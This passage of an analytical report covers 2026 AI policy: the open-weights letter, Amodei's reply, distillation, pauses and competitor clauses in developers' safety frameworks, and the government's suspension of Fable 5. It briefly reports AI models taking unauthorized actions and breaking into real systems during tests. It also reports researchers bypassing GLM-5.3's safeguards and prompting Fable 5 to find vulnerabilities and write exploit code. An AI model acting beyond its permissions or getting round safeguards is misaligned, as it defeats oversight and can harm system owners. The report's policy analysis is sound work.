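Parts of the Trump administration had already considered several ways to restrict such models, according to PPC Land's summary of a 20 July Axios report. The Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off American access without a licence. The White House had considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared harm to innovation stopped these plans, but some of them, such as the White House adviser Sriram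 Krishnan, had since left. One unnamed source said that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open-source models.

OpenAI's position was unclear. Krywko quotes the company's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, who wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Fortune (2026) reports that on 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists who asked about a ban that "having more models is a good thing", but did not directly oppose a ban.

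The next day Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the letter launched with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By the end of the day 32 had signed, including OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Google had joined by Monday 27 July. Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had joined by 28 July, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). Willison (2026) counted 235 companies by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*. The later list includes SpaceX, the parent of xAI, so Anthropic is the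 only one of the five developers that didn't sign.

The signatories' case is partly economic. Open weights let a hospital or a small business build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task, and they keep customers from depending on one supplier. On safety, the signatories concede that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can find flaws in a model they can inspect, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

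### Amodei's reply

On 27 July Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. His main worry was that an authoritarian government would build models more powerful than America's, and it made no difference to that danger whether the weights were open. He also worried about cyber and biological attacks, but a ban on use by American businesses would do little about those, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed three measures instead:

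- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China;
- a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs;
- mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei accepted much of the letter, but not the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

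David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, had accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. The charge is plausible because each of Amodei's three measures would hurt Anthropic's competitors. Chip controls would slow Chinese developers, and action on distillation would remove a cheap way to catch up. Testing could restrict open models the most, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls Amodei's statement ambiguous, because he supported only models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. His policy could therefore rule out the best open models without a formal ban. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that restricting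 access might favour large AI companies and wouldn't stop sophisticated attackers.

In Amodei's defence, he rejected the measure that would have protected American developers most directly, and his testing rule would apply to Anthropic's own models. He had described both dangers in an essay in January, six months before Kimi K3. Later evidence supports the concern about misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, but Epoch AI's list includes a similar warning from researchers outside the company, who used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

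The signatories had commercial interests too. State of AI points out that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models, and that Microsoft hosts both open and closed models. 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that free models let Meta undercut its closed rivals' subscriptions. OpenAI's and Google's signatures are harder to explain this way, since a ban on Chinese models would have helped them. They signed only after others had, when staying out was becoming embarrassing, so their signatures are weak evidence that they welcome the competition.

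Readers can't determine Amodei's motives from his statement, because sincere concern and commercial interest would lead Anthropic to propose much the same measures. His opposition to the ban is some evidence of sincerity, but he risked little because much of the industry had already opposed one. A better test would be whether Anthropic keeps supporting a rule that turns out to hurt it more than its open competitors.

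Washington didn't impose a ban. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that on 4 August the White House showed companies a voluntary testing framework that left out American open-weight models. The framework covered only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, though open ones might face review later if their abilities jumped, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). This was nearly the opposite of Amodei's proposal to test both open and closed models. Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had still not put the Chinese labs on the Entity List over distillation.

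### Distillation as an explanation for the narrow gap

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions and records its answers and, where possible, its reasoning. The developer then trains its own model to produce similar output. This takes far less computing than developing the same abilities from scratch. Amodei argues that distillation lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow, and that it can bring them within a few months of the best American models but not level with them.

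Moonshot disputes this. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Kimi's enterprise business, told Yicai that K3 was not a distilled copy and that its improvement came from original work on the model's architecture. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying. Axios reports that critics think Anthropic is in an awkward position to make the accusation because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books.

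Both explanations could be partly right. Outsiders can't easily check, because Moonshot knows what it trained on and Anthropic has the records of who used Claude. Anthropic says the copiers use many fake accounts, and that it often identifies these accounts only after much of the copying has happened.

Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history in ways that could expose the model's reasoning, and strengthened the separation between older and newer models. If distillation explains most of the narrow gap and these defences work, the lag should grow. In the first result since then, it shrank instead, from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in November. But Moonshot could have collected its training data before October, so the next few releases will be better evidence.

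If rivals depend on distillation, they can't start copying a closed developer's model until it is available, so a month of extra safety testing would delay them too and would cost the developer much less than in the example above. Better defences against distillation could also lengthen the developer's lead. If rivals are catching up through their own research, the extra testing wouldn't delay them much, better defences wouldn't help much, and the developer would need to plan for permanently shorter leads.

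### How the frameworks treat free rivals

The five frameworks treat freely available weights mainly as a source of danger. Anthropic and Google DeepMind set security standards to keep thieves from taking their weights. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax some safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them. Meta's framework covers whether Meta's own models are safe enough to release. None of the five appears to treat free models as a threat to the income that pays for safeguards, so each gets the grade "omitted". The developers' public positions in July add a little.

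| Developer | Grade for its framework | Position in July 2026 | Income at risk from parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Omitted | Didn't sign the letter; published Amodei's reply | Most of it |
| OpenAI | Omitted | Signed | Most of it |
| Google DeepMind | Omitted | Google signed | Limited, because Alphabet has search and advertising |
| Meta | Omitted | Signed | Little, because Meta lives on advertising |
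| xAI | Omitted | SpaceX signed | Part, because SpaceX has other businesses |

Amodei's reply comes closest to addressing the subject. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. He didn't discuss what Anthropic would do if the competition succeeded, so the reply rates no higher than "mentioned". The other four companies endorsed an argument that customers should stop paying frontier prices for every task, but didn't say how they would pay for safeguards if customers did. Warnings to investors about cheap rivals wouldn't raise any of these grades.

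For Anthropic and OpenAI, the omission meets most of the conditions for a blind spot. Free models could plausibly match paid ones, since they already do for some jobs. If that left either company unable to pay for safeguards it has promised, the problem would be serious and within the framework's purpose. The case is weaker for Google, Meta and xAI, which could pay for safeguards out of other income.

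A developer could object that parity would make its safeguards less important, because filters on a closed model prevent little harm if anyone can download an equally capable one. This is a good argument if free models match the closed one in every respect, but they could match it at customers' work before they match its dangerous abilities. If the cyber lag really is twice the general one, a company could lose much of its everyday business while its models were still the best available at hacking. It would also still have unreleased models, like the one that broke into Hugging Face, and would need money to monitor and guard them.

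A plan for this could be short. Anthropic, for instance, could name a trigger, such as two quarters in a row in which falling prices left it unable to cover its computing contracts. It could list the safeguards it would pay for first, set aside money for them in advance, and give the Responsible Scaling Officer the power to release the money.

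## Voluntary pauses and clauses about competitors

Every safety delay is commercially damaging to a developer with a short lead over its rivals, and a pause is the longest delay a safety framework can call for. During a pause, the developer earns no new revenue from the model, still has to pay its bills, and gives rivals time to catch up.

Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $45 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, or about $5.2 billion over a six-week pause. The company wouldn't waste all of that, since it could use the same chips to serve customers or study the safety of its existing models. But six weeks is almost half of the 93-day lead that closed models had over the best free one in early December 2026.

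A promise to pause is a good test of a plan because pausing means directly giving up income, whereas a company can add a filter or a bug bounty and keep launching models. Making the promise costs almost nothing, because the company loses income only if a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready. Whether the company still stands by the promise as that point approaches is more revealing.

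### How Anthropic's promise changed

In September 2023, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. It restated this commitment in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025. Under the commitment, Anthropic had to delay training or deployment until the safeguards were ready, even if its competitors went ahead.

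The 2023 text already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly enough to threaten a global catastrophe. By version 2.2, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. This wider exception relies on the marginal risk argument, the claim that a model adds little danger because other available models already pose the same danger.

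The old policy did make Anthropic spend money. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 protections, and it credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters for chemical and biological weapons. That month it also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people its ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that the main danger at that level was large numbers of users getting around the filters, not a few employees stealing the weights. The distinction is sensible, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as Anthropic first had to meet it.

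Version 3.0 dropped the general promise in February 2026. One reason was that the test results had become ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

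Anthropic had also hoped its thresholds would prompt governments to act, but the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The company doubted it could build the next level of safeguards alone, citing RAND's finding that SL5, a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

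Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. It deserves some credit for weakening the promise openly. But it did so before reaching those levels, so its promise to stop was never tested.

Anthropic lists every revision in the policy's changelog, up to the current version 3.4.

| Version | In effect | Change most relevant to a pause |
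|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promises not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Keeps the promise but defines safeguards less prescriptively |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Separates company plans from advice to the industry |
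| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the threshold for automated research |

### What Anthropic must do now

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem: the overall danger depends on several developers, and one that holds back alone may fall behind without making the world safer. The policy therefore has one column for the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other developers do, and another for its recommendations for the whole industry.

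The gap between what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends for developers widens as models become more dangerous. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even state-backed users and malicious employees couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan at that level is a set of projects, including experimental security research, central logs of its AI development and regular tests of its models' behaviour. These may well help, but they replace the condition for continuing that Anthropic set in its 2023 promise, which would have cost the company the most at this level. Anthropic doesn't have to stop if the projects fall short.

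The policy does make the marginal risk argument harder to use. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by this argument, its risk report must also cover:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how the comparison affected its assessment;
- the benefits of keeping its existing models or building better ones;
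- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

When the marginal risk argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report, in addition to management. Anthropic has also said it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies' models.

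The trustees' approval is a real check because they have no financial stake in the company. But the policy doesn't name anyone outside management to decide whether the argument played a major role. The extra approval also isn't necessary if a report concludes that the absolute risk is low, which gives executives some reason to prefer that conclusion.

Appendix A contains the promises that depend on competitors. It has three scenarios.

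| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Does it have to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
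| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing and better methods normally multiply effective scale by nine in a year, they would have to multiply it by about 81. Version 3.4 adds that steady progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't trigger either delay unless it was also highly capable in this sense.

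The appendix doesn't promise a delay if Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival. The first promise to delay requires Anthropic to have a clear lead, and the second requires all its competitors to have strong safeguards, so neither would apply. Yet the company says this situation is likely enough to prepare for. A single developer with a highly capable model and weak safeguards would cancel the second promise, however careful everyone else was.

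The first promise also lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic is three months ahead and needs six months to make its model safe, it must wait at first but may later proceed before the safety work is finished. The policy doesn't define how many months count as a significant lead.

Since version 3.1, the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances too, and the company says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic describes this as clarifying what was already true. The statement is useful as a sign of intent, but any company is free to pause its own work, so to count as a plan the text would need to specify when Anthropic would do so.

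### The pauses of 2026

The companies paused in 2026, but none of the pauses appears to have come from Appendix A. In the summer, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI said that moving its work into more secure environments caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

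Anthropic took similar steps after its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and paused some of the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 1 September it had resumed most of this training.

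The pause that Amodei announced on 30 November seems to have had several parts. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had delayed training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to the model's release. It also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused general releases until it could improve its filters against misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model. Amodei said the delay could grow if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

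Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees, some of them senior, from building models to safety and security. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, which suggests investors expected the delay to cost little or thought it would prevent something worse. A single day's price is weak evidence, though, especially since rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had spread over the weekend.

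These decisions are better evidence of seriousness than anything in the frameworks, since both companies gave up time that rivals could have used. But the companies also chose how long to stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, called the summer pauses a good first step (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*), but he wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify instead of "ad hoc decisions". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, judged OpenAI's pause a positive sign in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She thought a slowdown works when companies take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, which no fixed delay guarantees. Axios doubted that companies under market pressure could take that long.

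Anthropic has since made one promise with a definite length. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require perhaps 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026), and Amodei himself calls it a small first step and an experiment. The promise is firmer than the delays in Appendix A because it doesn't depend on what any competitor does.

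### Competitor clauses at the other companies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has both a rule for stopping and a way to relax its requirements. The company must halt development of a model that reaches a Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards that meet the standard for that level. But if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own. OpenAI set four conditions for doing this:

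- it rigorously confirms that the risks have changed;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it judges that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism when it appeared in April 2025. OpenAI's last condition is still stricter than anything Anthropic says about the marginal risk argument, because Anthropic must explain how its safeguards compare with its rivals' but doesn't have to keep them stronger. However, OpenAI has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust, whose approval could be hard to get.

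Google DeepMind's clause is broader than OpenAI's and doesn't list comparable conditions. In 2025 the company wrote that some protections do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

Meta's 2025 framework has no separate competitor clause, but its threshold for stopping development relies on a similar idea. Meta stops if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and the company can't reduce the risk enough. If another available model already made that scenario possible, Meta's would no longer be unique, and the reason to stop might disappear. The marginal risk argument therefore affects whether a model meets the threshold, before Meta has to decide whether to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, have to acknowledge that they are using the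 argument.

xAI's 2025 framework says that the company might temporarily shut down a system whose continued operation would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. It also sets maximum failure rates on certain tests as conditions for release. It seems to have no competitor clause, but it lets xAI weigh a model's expected benefits against its risks. A model that was useful to hackers might still be worth releasing if it helped defenders more.

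All five frameworks earn the grade "conditional" for a voluntary pause.

| Developer | Text | What would cause a pause | Why the grade isn't higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | A highly capable model, in two of three scenarios | Delay depends on competitors |
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | A Critical threshold without specified safeguards | Requirements may change if a rival's safeguards are weaker |
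| Google DeepMind | 2025 wording | A critical capability level without approved safeguards | Adoption may depend on the rest of the industry |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model that uniquely enables a catastrophe | The trigger depends on what other models can do |
| xAI | August 2025 | A running system that makes a catastrophe more likely, or failed tests | No clear decision-maker for a shutdown |

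The frameworks do much better on pauses than on free models, which they all omit. A company might pause because it finds that a model is dangerous, so pauses fall within the frameworks' purpose. None of the companies explains how it would cover its expenses during a long pause.

OpenAI made an older and more generous promise in its Charter, its 2018 statement of principles. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

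In Appendix A, Anthropic promises to delay when it is clearly ahead, whereas OpenAI's Charter promises to give way when OpenAI is behind. If both companies applied these promises sincerely, the leader would slow down and the follower would help it. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and the Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so it would also be graded "conditional". A company can easily find a reason why its closest competitor doesn't qualify. There is no sign that OpenAI has invoked the promise.

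### Whether a lone pause makes the world less safe

Anthropic's case against an unconditional promise to pause has four steps:

1. The total risk from AI depends on all frontier developers.
2. If a careful developer pauses, less careful ones carry on.
3. The careful developer falls behind and can no longer do useful safety research or influence the others.
4. The least careful developers then set the pace, so the world may be less safe than if the careful one had continued.

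Few people would dispute the first step, but one company's contribution could still be large. The developer with the most capable model may be creating a danger that no other model poses. Anthropic partly accepts this, since it promises to delay when it has a clear lead.

The second step fits awkwardly with Amodei's belief in a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because companies compete for staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in it. If this works for other practices, it might also work for pauses, and Johnson reports that the November pause was meant to encourage rivals to support a wider halt. But a pause costs far more to copy than most practices that attract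 recruits. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused in the summer, but each had its own security incidents to deal with, so this doesn't show that either copied the other.

How far a company falls behind depends on how long it stops. In the earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong with AI. A developer could therefore do valuable safety research for months on the models it already has. He also concedes that a race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. The third step becomes much more convincing if the pause lasts a year, because the company might lose the customers who fund the research.

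The last step compares the careful developer's influence with the harm others would do in its absence, but leaves out the harm the developer itself does by staying in the race. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. That is a bad trade if, as he believes, its best practices are still woefully inadequate. Häggström goes further and compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car and not just slow down.

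Amodei replies that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This commitment goes further than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because it doesn't depend on what competitors do, but he gives no test for deciding that safe development is impossible. If Anthropic concluded that safe development was possible in principle, but that its own safeguards weren't good enough yet and its rivals' were worse, the policy would let it continue.

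The Centre for the Governance of AI's criticism that the policy relies largely on self-reporting also applies here. The second step and every scenario in Appendix A require a judgement about competitors that is hard for Anthropic to make and for outsiders to check.

The argument is strong against promising an indefinite pause when careless rivals are close behind, but much weaker against promising a pause of a few weeks. A company could accept all four steps of the argument and still promise, for example, to wait up to eight weeks for missing safeguards whatever its competitors did. That would limit the commercial damage and still give outsiders a specific commitment to hold the company to.

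### When two rivals cite each other

Suppose developers A and B both adopt OpenAI's competitor clause, and someone could score the strength of their safeguards from 0 to 10. Both start at 10. Each may relax its safeguards if the other's are weaker, as long as its score stays at least one point higher.

If companies A and B each judge the other's safeguards accurately, neither has a reason to change its own. If a third developer releases a dangerous model with safeguards at level 4, A and B may both lower theirs to 5 but no further, because they must stay above the least careful developer.

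Mistakes about a rival's protections can push safeguards much lower. Each company knows its own protections in detail but can't see many of its rival's, which are kept secret. If each therefore underestimates the other's protections by two points and takes full advantage of the clause, both can keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other.

| Move | Company | Level it believes its rival has | Its own new level |
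|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | B | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | A | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | B | 5 | 6 |

After four moves, A is at 7 and B is at 6. Each company had good reason, on its own estimates, to think it was the more careful one. But each move left the company that made it one point below its rival, which broke the rule. Neither company could tell, so the rule alone wouldn't stop them from going further.

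OpenAI's other conditions could stop the slide. If A had to confirm B's level rigorously, it might discover its mistake. If A announced its adjustment, B could correct it in public. The condition about overall risk is less reliable, because each one-point step might add little danger even if the whole slide added a lot. It would work better if OpenAI measured the risk of each adjustment against its original safeguards rather than the latest ones.

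Now suppose that B follows Anthropic's policy instead. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic has promised to keep its ASL-3 protections or replace them with something at least as robust, whatever other companies do. This limits how far B's safeguards could weaken in that area. Anthropic's plan for models that automate research sets no comparable minimum, so the main obstacle to a marginal risk argument there would be having to persuade the board and the trust. A better safeguard at A could also lead B to improve its own, since Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match improvements that are within its means.

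The policies help less if both companies think they should pause. If neither has a clear lead, Anthropic isn't required to wait, and if neither can show that its model is safe, the promise to match careful competitors doesn't apply either. Each company could truthfully say that it would stop if the other did. Someone would have to arrange a joint pause, and no framework does this.

California's SB 53 would make a slide toward weaker safeguards more visible, because a company has to publish and explain material changes to its framework, but the company could still weaken it. Outside evaluators could do more to correct the mistaken beliefs about competitors that drive the slide. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. If the same evaluators worked inside companies A and B, they could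 tell A whether B's safeguards were really weaker without revealing how those safeguards worked.

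## Pauses and withdrawals ordered by governments

When two close rivals each refuse to stop alone, a government can stop both. It can also stop just one, with a few hours' notice, as the US Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026.

A pause mandate is a halt imposed by law, so unlike a voluntary pause, it ends when a government or court decides. A licensing rule is milder because it lets a developer continue once a regulator approves, although it works like a pause if the regulator refuses or is slow to answer. An order to withdraw a single model is a borderline case, because the company loses a product but can keep selling its older models and train the next one.

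| Measure | What stops | Who can end it | Income during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Whatever the company chooses | The company | Existing sales continue |
| Licensing rule | Models without approval | The regulator, case by case | Existing sales continue; new ones wait |
| Withdrawal of one model | Sales of that model | The government or a court | Only older models earn money |
| Halt to training | New training runs | The government or a court | Existing sales continue, but the products age |

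The June order met none of the three conditions that *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, sets for a "governed pause". Such a pause must apply to building the next model, begin before release, and follow a rule that the developer accepted in advance.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

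An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic would now need a licence to export either model or transfer it within the country. The controls covered everywhere outside the United States and every foreign person inside it, with financial and civil penalties for violations.

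The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 applied to foreign nationals and did not ban sales to Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. and covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to Fable 5. Its other models stayed on sale.

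The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. The official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) with a version of the marginal risk argument, reporting that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. The government classified its evidence, so outsiders have heard much more of Anthropic's side.

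On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). Four days later Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, ending what *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Most customers lost the newest model for nearly three weeks but could fall back on an older one. Security teams probably lost more, because they had been using the models to find flaws in their own code. Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Customers abroad learned that the US government could cut them off without warning. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access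 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

Anthropic seems to have done well financially despite the suspension. It made an operating profit in the second quarter, which included most of the suspension, and its revenue kept growing in the third. But it could still sell its older models, and the order ended quickly.

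### Whether anyone had planned for it

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dealt with pauses that the company chose, and no developer's framework appears to have covered an order like this one. *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI systems that do AI research, came closest to forecasting one. Anthropic published it on 4 June, eight days before the order. The essay describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI speeds up research while people still direct it, or AI systems build their own successors. A stall could follow from an outside shock, such as a sudden shortage of computing power or electricity. The essay doesn't include a government order among the shocks, and Anthropic thought a stall unlikely.

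The omission was understandable that week, because on 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing of advanced models, and the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that anyone betting on these companies should have seen government intervention coming. He has a point, since the Pentagon was already in a public fight with Anthropic over military use of its models. But he also wrongly expected the two sides to reconcile within 48 hours.

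Omitting it is less excusable now. In response to the episode, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for official testing. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of such workarounds with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These steps should make another order less likely, but they don't cover what Anthropic would do if one came. The company revised its scaling policy a week after Fable 5 returned, but the main change was to the threshold for automated research.

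The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). In August a group of senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to models. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) argues that a rigorous and predictable process requires legislation. Anthropic had made a similar argument on the night of the order, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

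### Proposals for stopping development by law

The most sweeping American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them.

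A developer would find two of these terms especially hard to plan for. The pause has no end date. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010, took a year to open, so six months would be optimistic. The definition of superintelligence is also broad, and includes any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, and its president said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A regulator could plausibly decide that the ban covered products already on sale. The new agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so a developer might lose its best model permanently.

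Casar has since turned to a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The American magazine Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that Casar called such a ban a priority for the next Congress. It could leave ordinary sales unaffected but might still slow a developer's next model considerably, because the companies increasingly rely on AI to write their code and run their experiments. The effect would depend heavily on how much human direction the law required.

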